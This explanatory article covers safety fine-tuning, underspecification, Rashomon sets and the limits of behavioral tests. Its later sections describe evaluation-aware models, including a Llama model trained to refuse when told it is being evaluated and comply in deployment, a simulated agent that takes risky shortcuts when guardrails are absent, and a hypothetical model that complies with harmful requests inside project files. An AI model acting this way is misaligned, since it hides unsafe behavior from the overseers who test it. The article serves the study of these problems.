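# Safety fine-tuning as selection among behaviorally equivalent solutions

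## What safety fine-tuning does, and when two models count as equivalent

Safety fine-tuning is a stage in training AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing. They then fine-tune it on a limited set of examples, aiming to make it refuse harmful requests and behave honestly and helpfully. Users will send it requests that resemble none of those examples, and many different models would behave well on the examples yet differ on other requests. Does training tend to produce a model that is safe on all requests, or one that only looks safe on requests like the examples?

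### How developers make a chat model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect text from across the internet, cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjust the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. With $\theta$ for the weights and $D$ for the collection of text, they minimize

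$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the token that comes next. It does not measure whether the text is harmful or honest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

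Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) prompts a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar.

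Supervised fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into one that answers questions. Developers train it on example conversations with the same next-token loss as before, but they usually compute the loss only on the responses, so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict questions. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 such examples; Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million. A safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and training on it makes the model more likely to give that refusal after that request.

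Preference training follows. People, or other models, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model $r$ to these choices, so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. The language model, written $\pi$, then generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely:

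$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of training prompts. The second term, with strength $\beta$, penalizes the model according to how far its answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains directly on the marked pairs, without a separate reward model. A newer kind of reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

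Safety data can enter at any of these points. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) added three public safety datasets to supervised fine-tuning and then ran DPO. They left out the recipe's reinforcement learning stages because those add no safety data. Most pipelines also do safety training after pretraining, though *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) proposes moving some of it earlier, into a stage that still uses the language modeling objective.

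Both objectives are averages over sampled inputs, written $x \sim D$ in the formulas. Even the penalty for drifting from the starting model compares the two models only on training prompts. Training also changes behavior on other inputs, because the same weights produce the answer to every prompt, but no term in either objective measures that change. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *You Are What You Eat*: most alignment methods work by shaping the data, and so affect the model's inner workings only indirectly.

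Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. But a test also covers only a sample of inputs, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

### Some terms

The training distribution is the real or notional source of the training inputs, including how often each kind of input appears. In a held-out test, developers score the model on inputs from this distribution that they kept out of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract no longer holds under distribution shift, when the model later receives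 inputs from a different distribution. A stress test evaluates the model on inputs chosen to reveal differences that ordinary held-out tests miss.

A random seed is the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the pretraining seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The seed for later training sets only the order of the examples, because the starting weights come from the base model. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training procedure favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It can come from the network's design, the optimization algorithm, or the pretrained weights.

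A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which can be as small as one word. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the standard case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

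### What "equivalent" means

Two models are behaviorally equivalent when they behave the same, within a stated tolerance, on a stated distribution of inputs. For refusals this is easy to write down. Let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ be the probabilities that two models refuse request $x$. They are equivalent on distribution $P$ with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)|\,\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

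Some other measure of behavior could take the place of refusal. What cannot be dropped is the mention of $P$ and $\varepsilon$.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses a stricter definition with no tolerance, in which two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under an evaluation if they predict exactly the same distribution over everything the evaluator could record. Santos-Grueiro stresses that the definition implies nothing about inputs outside the evaluation.

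Exact equality is the simpler definition, but nobody can observe it in practice. Chang and colleagues drew 20 responses per prompt from each model, and at that sample size two identical models would look slightly different by chance. The definition therefore allows a tolerance, but this means two models can count as equivalent on a distribution that includes a case where they differ, provided the case is rare enough. Suppose that one request in 100,000 under $P$ arrives in some unusual context where one model always refuses and the other never does. This adds only 0.00001 to the average difference between them.

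Equal scores are an even weaker condition. Two models that each refuse 95% of harmful requests may fail on the same 5% or on a different 5%. If their failures don't overlap, they disagree on 10% of the harmful requests. A Rashomon set, discussed in the next section, groups models by loss, so its members can disagree in this way.

Having the same weights is a much stronger condition than behavioral equivalence, and it is mostly irrelevant to safety. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its output on any input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) therefore sorts weight settings into classes, each of which computes a single function. Networks can also compute the same mapping through different internal representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines such networks, which differ in how sensitive they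 are to noise.

Behaving the same on every input is a weaker condition than having the same weights, but it guarantees equivalence on any distribution. In safety testing, people are tempted to make the reverse inference, that models equivalent on one distribution behave the same everywhere. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), cautions against this: two models may agree on a set of inputs merely because those inputs are easy, and unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify the differences between them.

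### Three models that pass the same test

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several thousand harmful requests, such as "How can I poison my neighbor's dog?" The requests are all in plain English, and each is paired with a refusal. This training could produce three different models that all refuse every request in the set.

Model A refuses because the request would cause harm. "Because" here refers to what the refusal depends on, whatever the model's motives may be. Model A still refuses when a harmful request is reworded, and it answers when a request keeps the alarming words but is no longer harmful. Model B refuses because of the wording. The harmful requests in the data share a vocabulary and a blunt way of asking, and model B's refusals depend on those features. Model C behaves like model A except in one context that the data lacks. In this example, that context is work as a coding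 agent, where the request appears inside a project file that the model is editing.

| Model | What its refusals depend on | Plain request from the training set | Same request, reworded as a scene in a short story | Plain request inside a project file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harm | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| B | Wording | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
| C | Harm, except in one context | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

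If the three models also give the same probabilities to every possible answer on the training prompts, they have exactly the same supervised loss, reward and drift penalty. A held-out test of more plain requests doesn't distinguish them either. One reworded prompt is enough to expose model B, but a tester has to think of the project file to expose model C.

Both flawed models are plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, as one would expect if refusals depend partly on wording. Chang and colleagues found that all of their models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests, so these requests do little to distinguish models. Model C behaves like a model with a backdoor, except that nobody planted the backdoor.

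A developer can rule out some of these models by widening the data. If the developer adds reworded requests, model B no longer ties with the others. Adding harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program, also separates it from them, since model B would refuse those too. Among existing datasets of this kind, WildJailbreak supplies adversarial requests and XGuard-Train extends safety data to conversations of several turns. But models whose faults lie in contexts the larger dataset does not cover still remain, and there is no obvious point at which the list of contexts is complete.

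The three models are idealizations. A real model might track harm closely when the subject is weapons but rely on wording when it is fraud.

### The question and three candidate answers

Even with a fixed base model and fixed data, a fine-tuning procedure can return different models that are behaviorally equivalent on the training distribution, within some small tolerance. How likely is each kind of model, and what changes those odds?

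One answer is that training selects models of type A. On this view, a base model has already learned a usable notion of harm from human writing, and a few thousand refusals are enough to connect its behavior to that notion. Lambert reports that RLHF generalizes far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning, which gives this view some support. But this only compares two methods, and RLHF could generalize better and still leave gaps like model C's.

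A second answer is that the selection is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a training pipeline sensitive only to held-out performance will return "an arbitrarily chosen predictor" from the near-best ones. Details that no developer chose with safety in mind, such as the random seed, would then determine whether a run ends in A, B or C.

The remaining possibility is that training selects by a bias that may or may not favor safety. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that it does not. Human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases, so a shortcut that complies on most training inputs may be simpler for a network to represent than the values are. If training favors simple solutions, it would then favor something like model B. But the direction of the bias depends on what is simple for a pretrained network. If the network already represents harm, tying refusals to harm could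 be a smaller change than tying them to a list of phrasings, and the same bias would favor model A.

These answers imply different results when someone repeats the training with a new seed. If selection is arbitrary, the new model should often behave differently from the old one outside the training distribution. Under the other two answers, the models should agree, but agreement alone would not be reassuring, since a procedure that returned model B every time would also produce it. The answers can also be combined. For example, a bias might reliably exclude model B but leave the choice between A and C to chance.

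## Underspecification and Rashomon sets in machine learning

The worry that training picks arbitrarily among equally good models comes from an older problem in statistics. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, imagines two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the standard checks, but they describe differently how the inputs produce the outcome. Such cases arise easily because there are 142,506 ways to choose five variables from 30 candidates, and many of the resulting models may predict almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

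Breiman was concerned with explanation. His point, which Rudin (2025) restates in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, was that if several models fit equally well, nobody can tell from the fit which of them generated the data. For safety fine-tuning, the concern is instead how the models behave on new inputs. Later researchers worked toward this question by first defining the set of good models, then measuring how much its members disagree, and then testing them on unfamiliar data.

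### From an effect to a set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, defined a Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of some reference model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, measured from the best model in the class instead:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

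Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, such as all neural networks of a certain design, $\hat{L}$ is the average loss on the training data, and $\hat{f}$ is a model in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest loss. The researcher chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Fisher and colleagues use the set to measure how much a good model has to rely on a particular variable. They scramble the variable and divide the model's new loss by its old one. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the loss doubles. They report the lowest and highest ratios among all models in the set. In a set containing models A and B from the previous section, reliance on wording would range from almost none to nearly total.

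Semenova and colleagues measure the size of the Rashomon set as a fraction of the volume of the whole model class. They consider a large set desirable because it is more likely to contain a model with some further useful property, such as simplicity or fairness. By the same reasoning, the more models pass a developer's safety tests, the more likely it is that at least one of them is safe everywhere. But a developer who trains once gets only one model from the set, and it may not be a safe one. The models in the set can also be far apart. Semenova and colleagues point out that they may come from separate local minima, which are points where the loss is lower than at all nearby points.

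### How much good models can disagree

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, gave a name to disagreement within the set. A problem has predictive multiplicity if some near-best model $h$ contradicts the baseline model $h_0$ on at least one training example. They measure how severe it is in two ways:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)].$$

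Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one near-best model predicts differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if one other near-best model replaced the baseline.

Their small example has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, with the same label at opposite corners. No straight line can separate the labels, so a linear classifier can get at most three corners right. There are four ways to do this, each with 75% accuracy and a different corner wrong. Switching from one to any other changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. Every point receives a conflicting prediction from at least one competitor, so the ambiguity is 100%.

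Something similar can happen with real data. Marx and colleagues studied records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A linear model 1% less accurate than the best one gave predictions that conflicted with the best model's for over 17% of the people in the data. The choice among such models affected the predictions for 44% of the people.

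They also proved a limit on disagreement. If $\hat{R}(h_0)$ is the baseline's error rate, then

$$\text{discrepancy} \le 2\hat{R}(h_0) + \varepsilon.$$

When two classifiers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. In safety fine-tuning, error rates on the training examples can be very low. If two models each mishandle at most 0.1% of these examples, they can make opposite decisions on at most 0.2% of them. This limit applies only to the training examples, and the same two models could disagree every time on a kind of request that the data lacks.

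Underspecification differs from predictive multiplicity, which concerns familiar data. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other inputs. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) draw this distinction in *Predicting is not Understanding* and demonstrate underspecification with several models trained to answer questions about photographs. A penalty pushed each model to use different visual features from the others. Three of the models gave identical answers on most of the familiar data while relying on different parts of the pictures.

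### Sampling a set too large to list

Researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple classes of model, such as sparse decision trees and sparse scoring systems (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Allocation Multiplicity*). They cannot do this for neural networks, because the weights vary continuously and any network comfortably within the tolerance has infinitely many near neighbors that are also within it. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 340 million weights would have $2^{340{,}000{,}000}$ versions to check. The Rashomon set is also defined relative to the lowest possible loss, and Fisher and colleagues note that finding this minimum for a neural network is an open problem.

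Researchers therefore sample models, most often by training the same network many times with different random seeds and keeping the models whose scores are close enough to the best. Jain and colleagues also mention training on resampled data, altering the weights of a finished model, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, describes methods that require less computation because they search near one trained model instead of retraining. These methods are likely to miss models in a distant local minimum.

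None of these methods samples the set evenly. Any disagreement among the sampled models also exists in the set, but the sampling can miss models that disagree, so D'Amour and colleagues describe retraining as a conservative test. Uneven sampling is partly an advantage for learning what training selects, though, because repeated runs show which members of the set the procedure returns and how often. A complete list of the members would not provide this information.

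The number of near-best models does not reliably indicate how differently they behave. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 small networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often left fewer near-best models than varying the data order or dropout did, but those models often disagreed more.

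### One epidemic, two forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of epidemics. A population of $N$ people consists of $S$ who are susceptible, $I$ who are infected and $R$ who have recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries.

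Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \Big(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\Big) I.$$

Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts determine little beyond this rate, so any two pairs $(\beta, D)$ with the same rate fit the counts equally well.

Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 a day. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ that lasts 10 days would explain this, since $0.3 - 1/10 = 0.2$, and so would a disease with $\beta = 0.7$ that lasts 2 days, since $0.7 - 1/2 = 0.2$. In both cases, infections would grow about 55-fold in the first 20 days if they started from a small enough number.

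The forecasts separate later, when the disease begins to run out of susceptible people. Let $R_0 = \beta D$, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. Infections peak when new infections and recoveries balance, which happens when $S/N = 1/R_0$. Dividing the equation for $I$ by the one for $S$ and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

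$$\frac{I_{\text{peak}}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

| Transmission rate β (per day) | Infectious period D (days) | Early growth rate (per day) | R₀ = βD | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% |

In a city of a million people, the first forecast predicts that about 300,000 people will be ill at once, and the second predicts about 45,000. A hospital planner would want to know which is right but couldn't tell from the early case counts.

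In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the forecaster fitted the same equations that generated the data, so the model had exactly the right form. The fitting procedure still returned different forecasts depending on its initial guess for $D$. More case counts from the same early weeks would barely help. A different kind of measurement, such as a study of how long patients remain infectious, would help because it fixes $D$, and the growth rate then fixes $\beta$. Similarly, more plain requests would not expose model C, but a few examples with project files could.

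### What retraining showed in older models

The experiments in this part used image classifiers and small language models from before 2021, which produced a label or a score rather than conversation and had no safety fine-tuning. They still establish that underspecification occurs in real neural networks, and Chang and colleagues later applied the same method to jailbreaks of chat models.

D'Amour and colleagues retrained each model many times with the same data and network design, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. They first checked that the resulting models scored almost equally on an ordinary held-out test. Then they ran stress tests to see how widely the scores varied, whether the ordinary score predicted the stress-test score, and whether the differences were systematic or just noise.

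For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger classifier, all from the same pretrained weights. They stress-tested both classifiers on ImageNet test photographs with heavy artificial corruption and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

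| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied in accuracy more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test, and the BiT copies varied about 20 times as much under altered contrast. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped, because that score showed no clear correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images. BiT is the closer parallel to safety fine-tuning, since its copies shared their pretrained weights and diverged only in fine-tuning. Pretraining on a huge dataset made BiT much more accurate on corrupted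 images, but accuracy still varied between its copies.

However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Altered brightness and ObjectNet both produced little variation. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies did disagree on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object, but part of that increase is expected from models that are wrong three-quarters of the time.

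The language experiments used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of the 340-million-parameter version with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on each of several tasks. On one task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a gender stereotype about an occupation might influence the model. For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between its gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, they ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

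Accuracy on either task was only weakly related to reliance on stereotypes, so a model could rely on them much less without losing accuracy. The pretraining seed also mattered. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to resemble one another, especially in the pronoun task, even across 20 separate fine-tuning runs. A developer who fine-tunes a single base model therefore inherits tendencies that nobody chose, and repeating the fine-tuning will not show how much another base model would have differed.

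McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an even wider spread from fine-tuning alone. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer changed between runs. On the ordinary test, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions, so they were close to behaviorally equivalent as well as similar in score.

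The stress test contained sentence pairs that share all their words but differ in grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", so a model that predicts entailment whenever the words overlap will get this pair wrong. On these subject-object swaps, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. Even the best models had not properly learned that swapping subject and object changes the meaning. Accuracy varied much less in most of the test's other categories.

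McCoy and colleagues think this probably happens because the loss has many local minima that training could equally well reach, so small chance differences in training determine which one the network reaches. Later work on the same 100 models is consistent with this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models that handled word overlap relatively well lie in separate basins of the loss from those that relied on it.

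Some of the variation in test scores between seeds is noise from using a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated this noise from real differences between models by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. Noise of this size could hide small differences between models, but it could not produce a range from 0% to 66%.

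### When the data favor the wrong rule

Underspecification is only one reason a model can pass its tests and then fail in use. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with structural failure, in which a model does better on the training data by learning the wrong rule. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was a good predictor of cancer in the training photographs, and it carried information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the image might lack. A classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the held-out test, but the ink would be missing from photographs of patients no doctor had yet seen.

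The two cases differ in whether the right rule scores worse than a wrong one on the familiar data. In the skin example it does, so the best-scoring model must be flawed. Under underspecification, the right rule scores the same as some wrong ones, and training may or may not find it. Safety fine-tuning can fail in either way. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer flattering ones, a reward model that fits their choices will reward flattery, and better optimization will only make the assistant more flattering. Model C is a case of underspecification, because nothing in its training data counts for or against complying inside project files.

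Fixing a structural failure requires data that no longer reward the wrong rule. If the procedure is underspecified, a developer can instead add a requirement that separates the tied models, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce ordinary performance.

Retraining can only partly show which problem one has. Differences between runs suggest underspecification, but a flaw that every run shares may not come from the data. For example, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models failed on passive sentences. They inferred from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators had helped the managers, and no model got more than 4% of such cases right. Retraining with different seeds cannot show whether the training data favored this error or whether the network and its pretraining favored it among solutions that fit the data equally well.

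### Does a good ordinary score carry over?

Some evidence suggests that ordinary tests are more informative than these results imply. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 image models, old and new, on both familiar and shifted data. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, with the scales stretched near 0% and 100%, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, and for 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. Changing the network's design, its size, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but rarely off it. On such shifts, two models with the same ordinary score should have nearly the same shifted score, so the choice between them would matter little for overall accuracy.

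This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results. Miller and colleagues' models range from poor to excellent, and over such a range, models that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too. D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose ordinary scores differ by a fraction of a point, where the general trend predicts almost nothing. Models with equal accuracy can also fail in different ways, on shifted data as well as familiar data.

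The line also does not always appear. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumors in tissue images on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. When they added simple random noise to small photographs, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

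Later work has extended and limited the finding. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often pairs of models agree to predict how well they will do on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the correlation, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse on shifted data. Teney and colleagues conclude that ordinary performance cannot identify the best model for shifted data without further assumptions about the shift.

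One such assumption, that the direction of the shift is independent of the model, is especially doubtful for chat models. To explain the straight lines, Miller and colleagues analyzed a simple mathematical case and proved that the relationship holds under this assumption, nearly exactly when the inputs have many dimensions. The relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the model chooses the shift. D'Amour and colleagues found a matching result in a simplified neural network with random features. They chose a small shift to harm one trained model, and it roughly tripled that model's error while barely affecting another model with the same error on unshifted data. People who write jailbreaks also adapt their inputs to the model, trying different phrasings until one works. A correlation measured on new photographs of familiar objects is therefore weak evidence about how a model will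 respond to jailbreaks.

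## What behavioral tests can and cannot prove about a model

A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning produced model A or model C will probably run more tests, usually behavioral ones, in which the tester sends inputs and sees only the outputs. A finite number of tests can miss a rare failure, though statistics can precisely bound its rate. A separate problem is that even unlimited tests may never reach the context where the two models differ.

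### The indistinguishability theorem

Santos-Grueiro asks what behavioral tests could establish if sampling noise were no obstacle. An evaluation regime $E$ is a fixed testing procedure, such as a benchmark, that determines a finite set $H_E$ of conversations the tester might observe. A hypothesis $\theta$ specifies how the model would respond in every possible conversation, tested or not. Models A, B and C are three such hypotheses.

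The model may also receive a signal $z$, which is any information that correlates with being tested, such as an instruction announcing the test or formatting typical of benchmarks. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on such a signal. The term does not imply intent, so it also covers a model that has merely overfitted to the format of the tests.

Let $o_i$ be the tester's $i$-th message, $a_i$ the model's reply, and $c_i$ everything that came before that message. The probability that the test produces a particular conversation of $t$ turns is

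$$\Pr{}_\theta(\text{conversation}) = \sum_{z} \Pr(z) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \Pr(o_i \mid c_i)\,\Pr{}_\theta(a_i \mid c_i, o_i, z).$$

Only the last factor, the probability of the model's reply, depends on the model. Suppose two hypotheses give the same reply probabilities throughout $H_E$, for every signal that can occur during the tests. Then the whole expression is the same for both, and so is the distribution of any score the tester computes from the conversations. All the hypotheses that match the true one in this way form its indistinguishability set. No method of judging the results can separate members of this set, however many times the tester repeats the tests.

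The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes only the conversations in $H_E$.
2. The class of models is rich enough to include some whose behavior depends on the signal.
3. At least two hypotheses agree throughout $H_E$ but differ elsewhere.

It follows that no test within the regime can determine which of those two hypotheses is true.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption. The second is not strictly necessary. Model C passes every test, even though nothing signals that it is being tested, because no test contains a project file. However, such a signal makes the problem harder to fix. Adding project files to the tests would expose model C, but a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would pass the new tests too.

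Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but are present only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while the other takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Across 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

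The paper also gives an upper bound on how much behavior can change between tests and real use. Let $I$ be the information, in nats, that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in, when both are equally likely. The probability of any given behavior can differ between the settings by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. If $I = 0.005$, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the model can tell the settings apart perfectly, $I$ is about 0.69 and the formula sets no limit. Making tests more realistic therefore helps, although current models can often pick up on subtle cues. In a follow-up paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro trained models to discard this information. The training suppressed misbehavior in three constructed cases, sometimes even though a classifier could still identify the setting from the model's internal activity. It is not guaranteed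 to eliminate such behavior.

### What a small Llama model adds

To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. The same prompts appeared with two different instructions, one identifying the setting as an evaluation and the other as deployment. The correct output was a label meaning "refuse" in evaluation and a label meaning "comply" in deployment. On new prompts with the same instructions, the model chose the correct label every time, so a tester who used only the evaluation instructions would have seen a model that always refuses.

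The switch depended on the particular wording of the instructions, not the general idea of a test. With reworded instructions, the model produced the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In two-thirds of the cases it produced no valid label, and the valid labels were almost all refusals, even when the instructions described deployment.

The proof assumes that a suitable pair of hypotheses exists. The experiment provides a real model that belongs to such a pair and shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce it. Santos-Grueiro also treats the result as an answer to people who expect training to avoid conditional behavior because it is more complicated. But the training examples directly rewarded conditional behavior, so a model that always refused would have had a higher loss. A fair test of a preference for simplicity would need data that both models fit equally well.

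### Zero failures in 10,000 tests

Now suppose that the test inputs come from exactly the same distribution as real use, so that no context is missing. If the model fails each test independently with probability $p$, it passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

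If a model passes all 10,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such test runs would be free of failures. But at a rate of 3 in 10,000, 10 million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, since the result only sets an upper limit.

Doctors face the same problem when a small drug trial produces no adverse events. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article with a seminal discussion of why zero observed events does not mean zero risk. Kaur (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The table shows how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every test.

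| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

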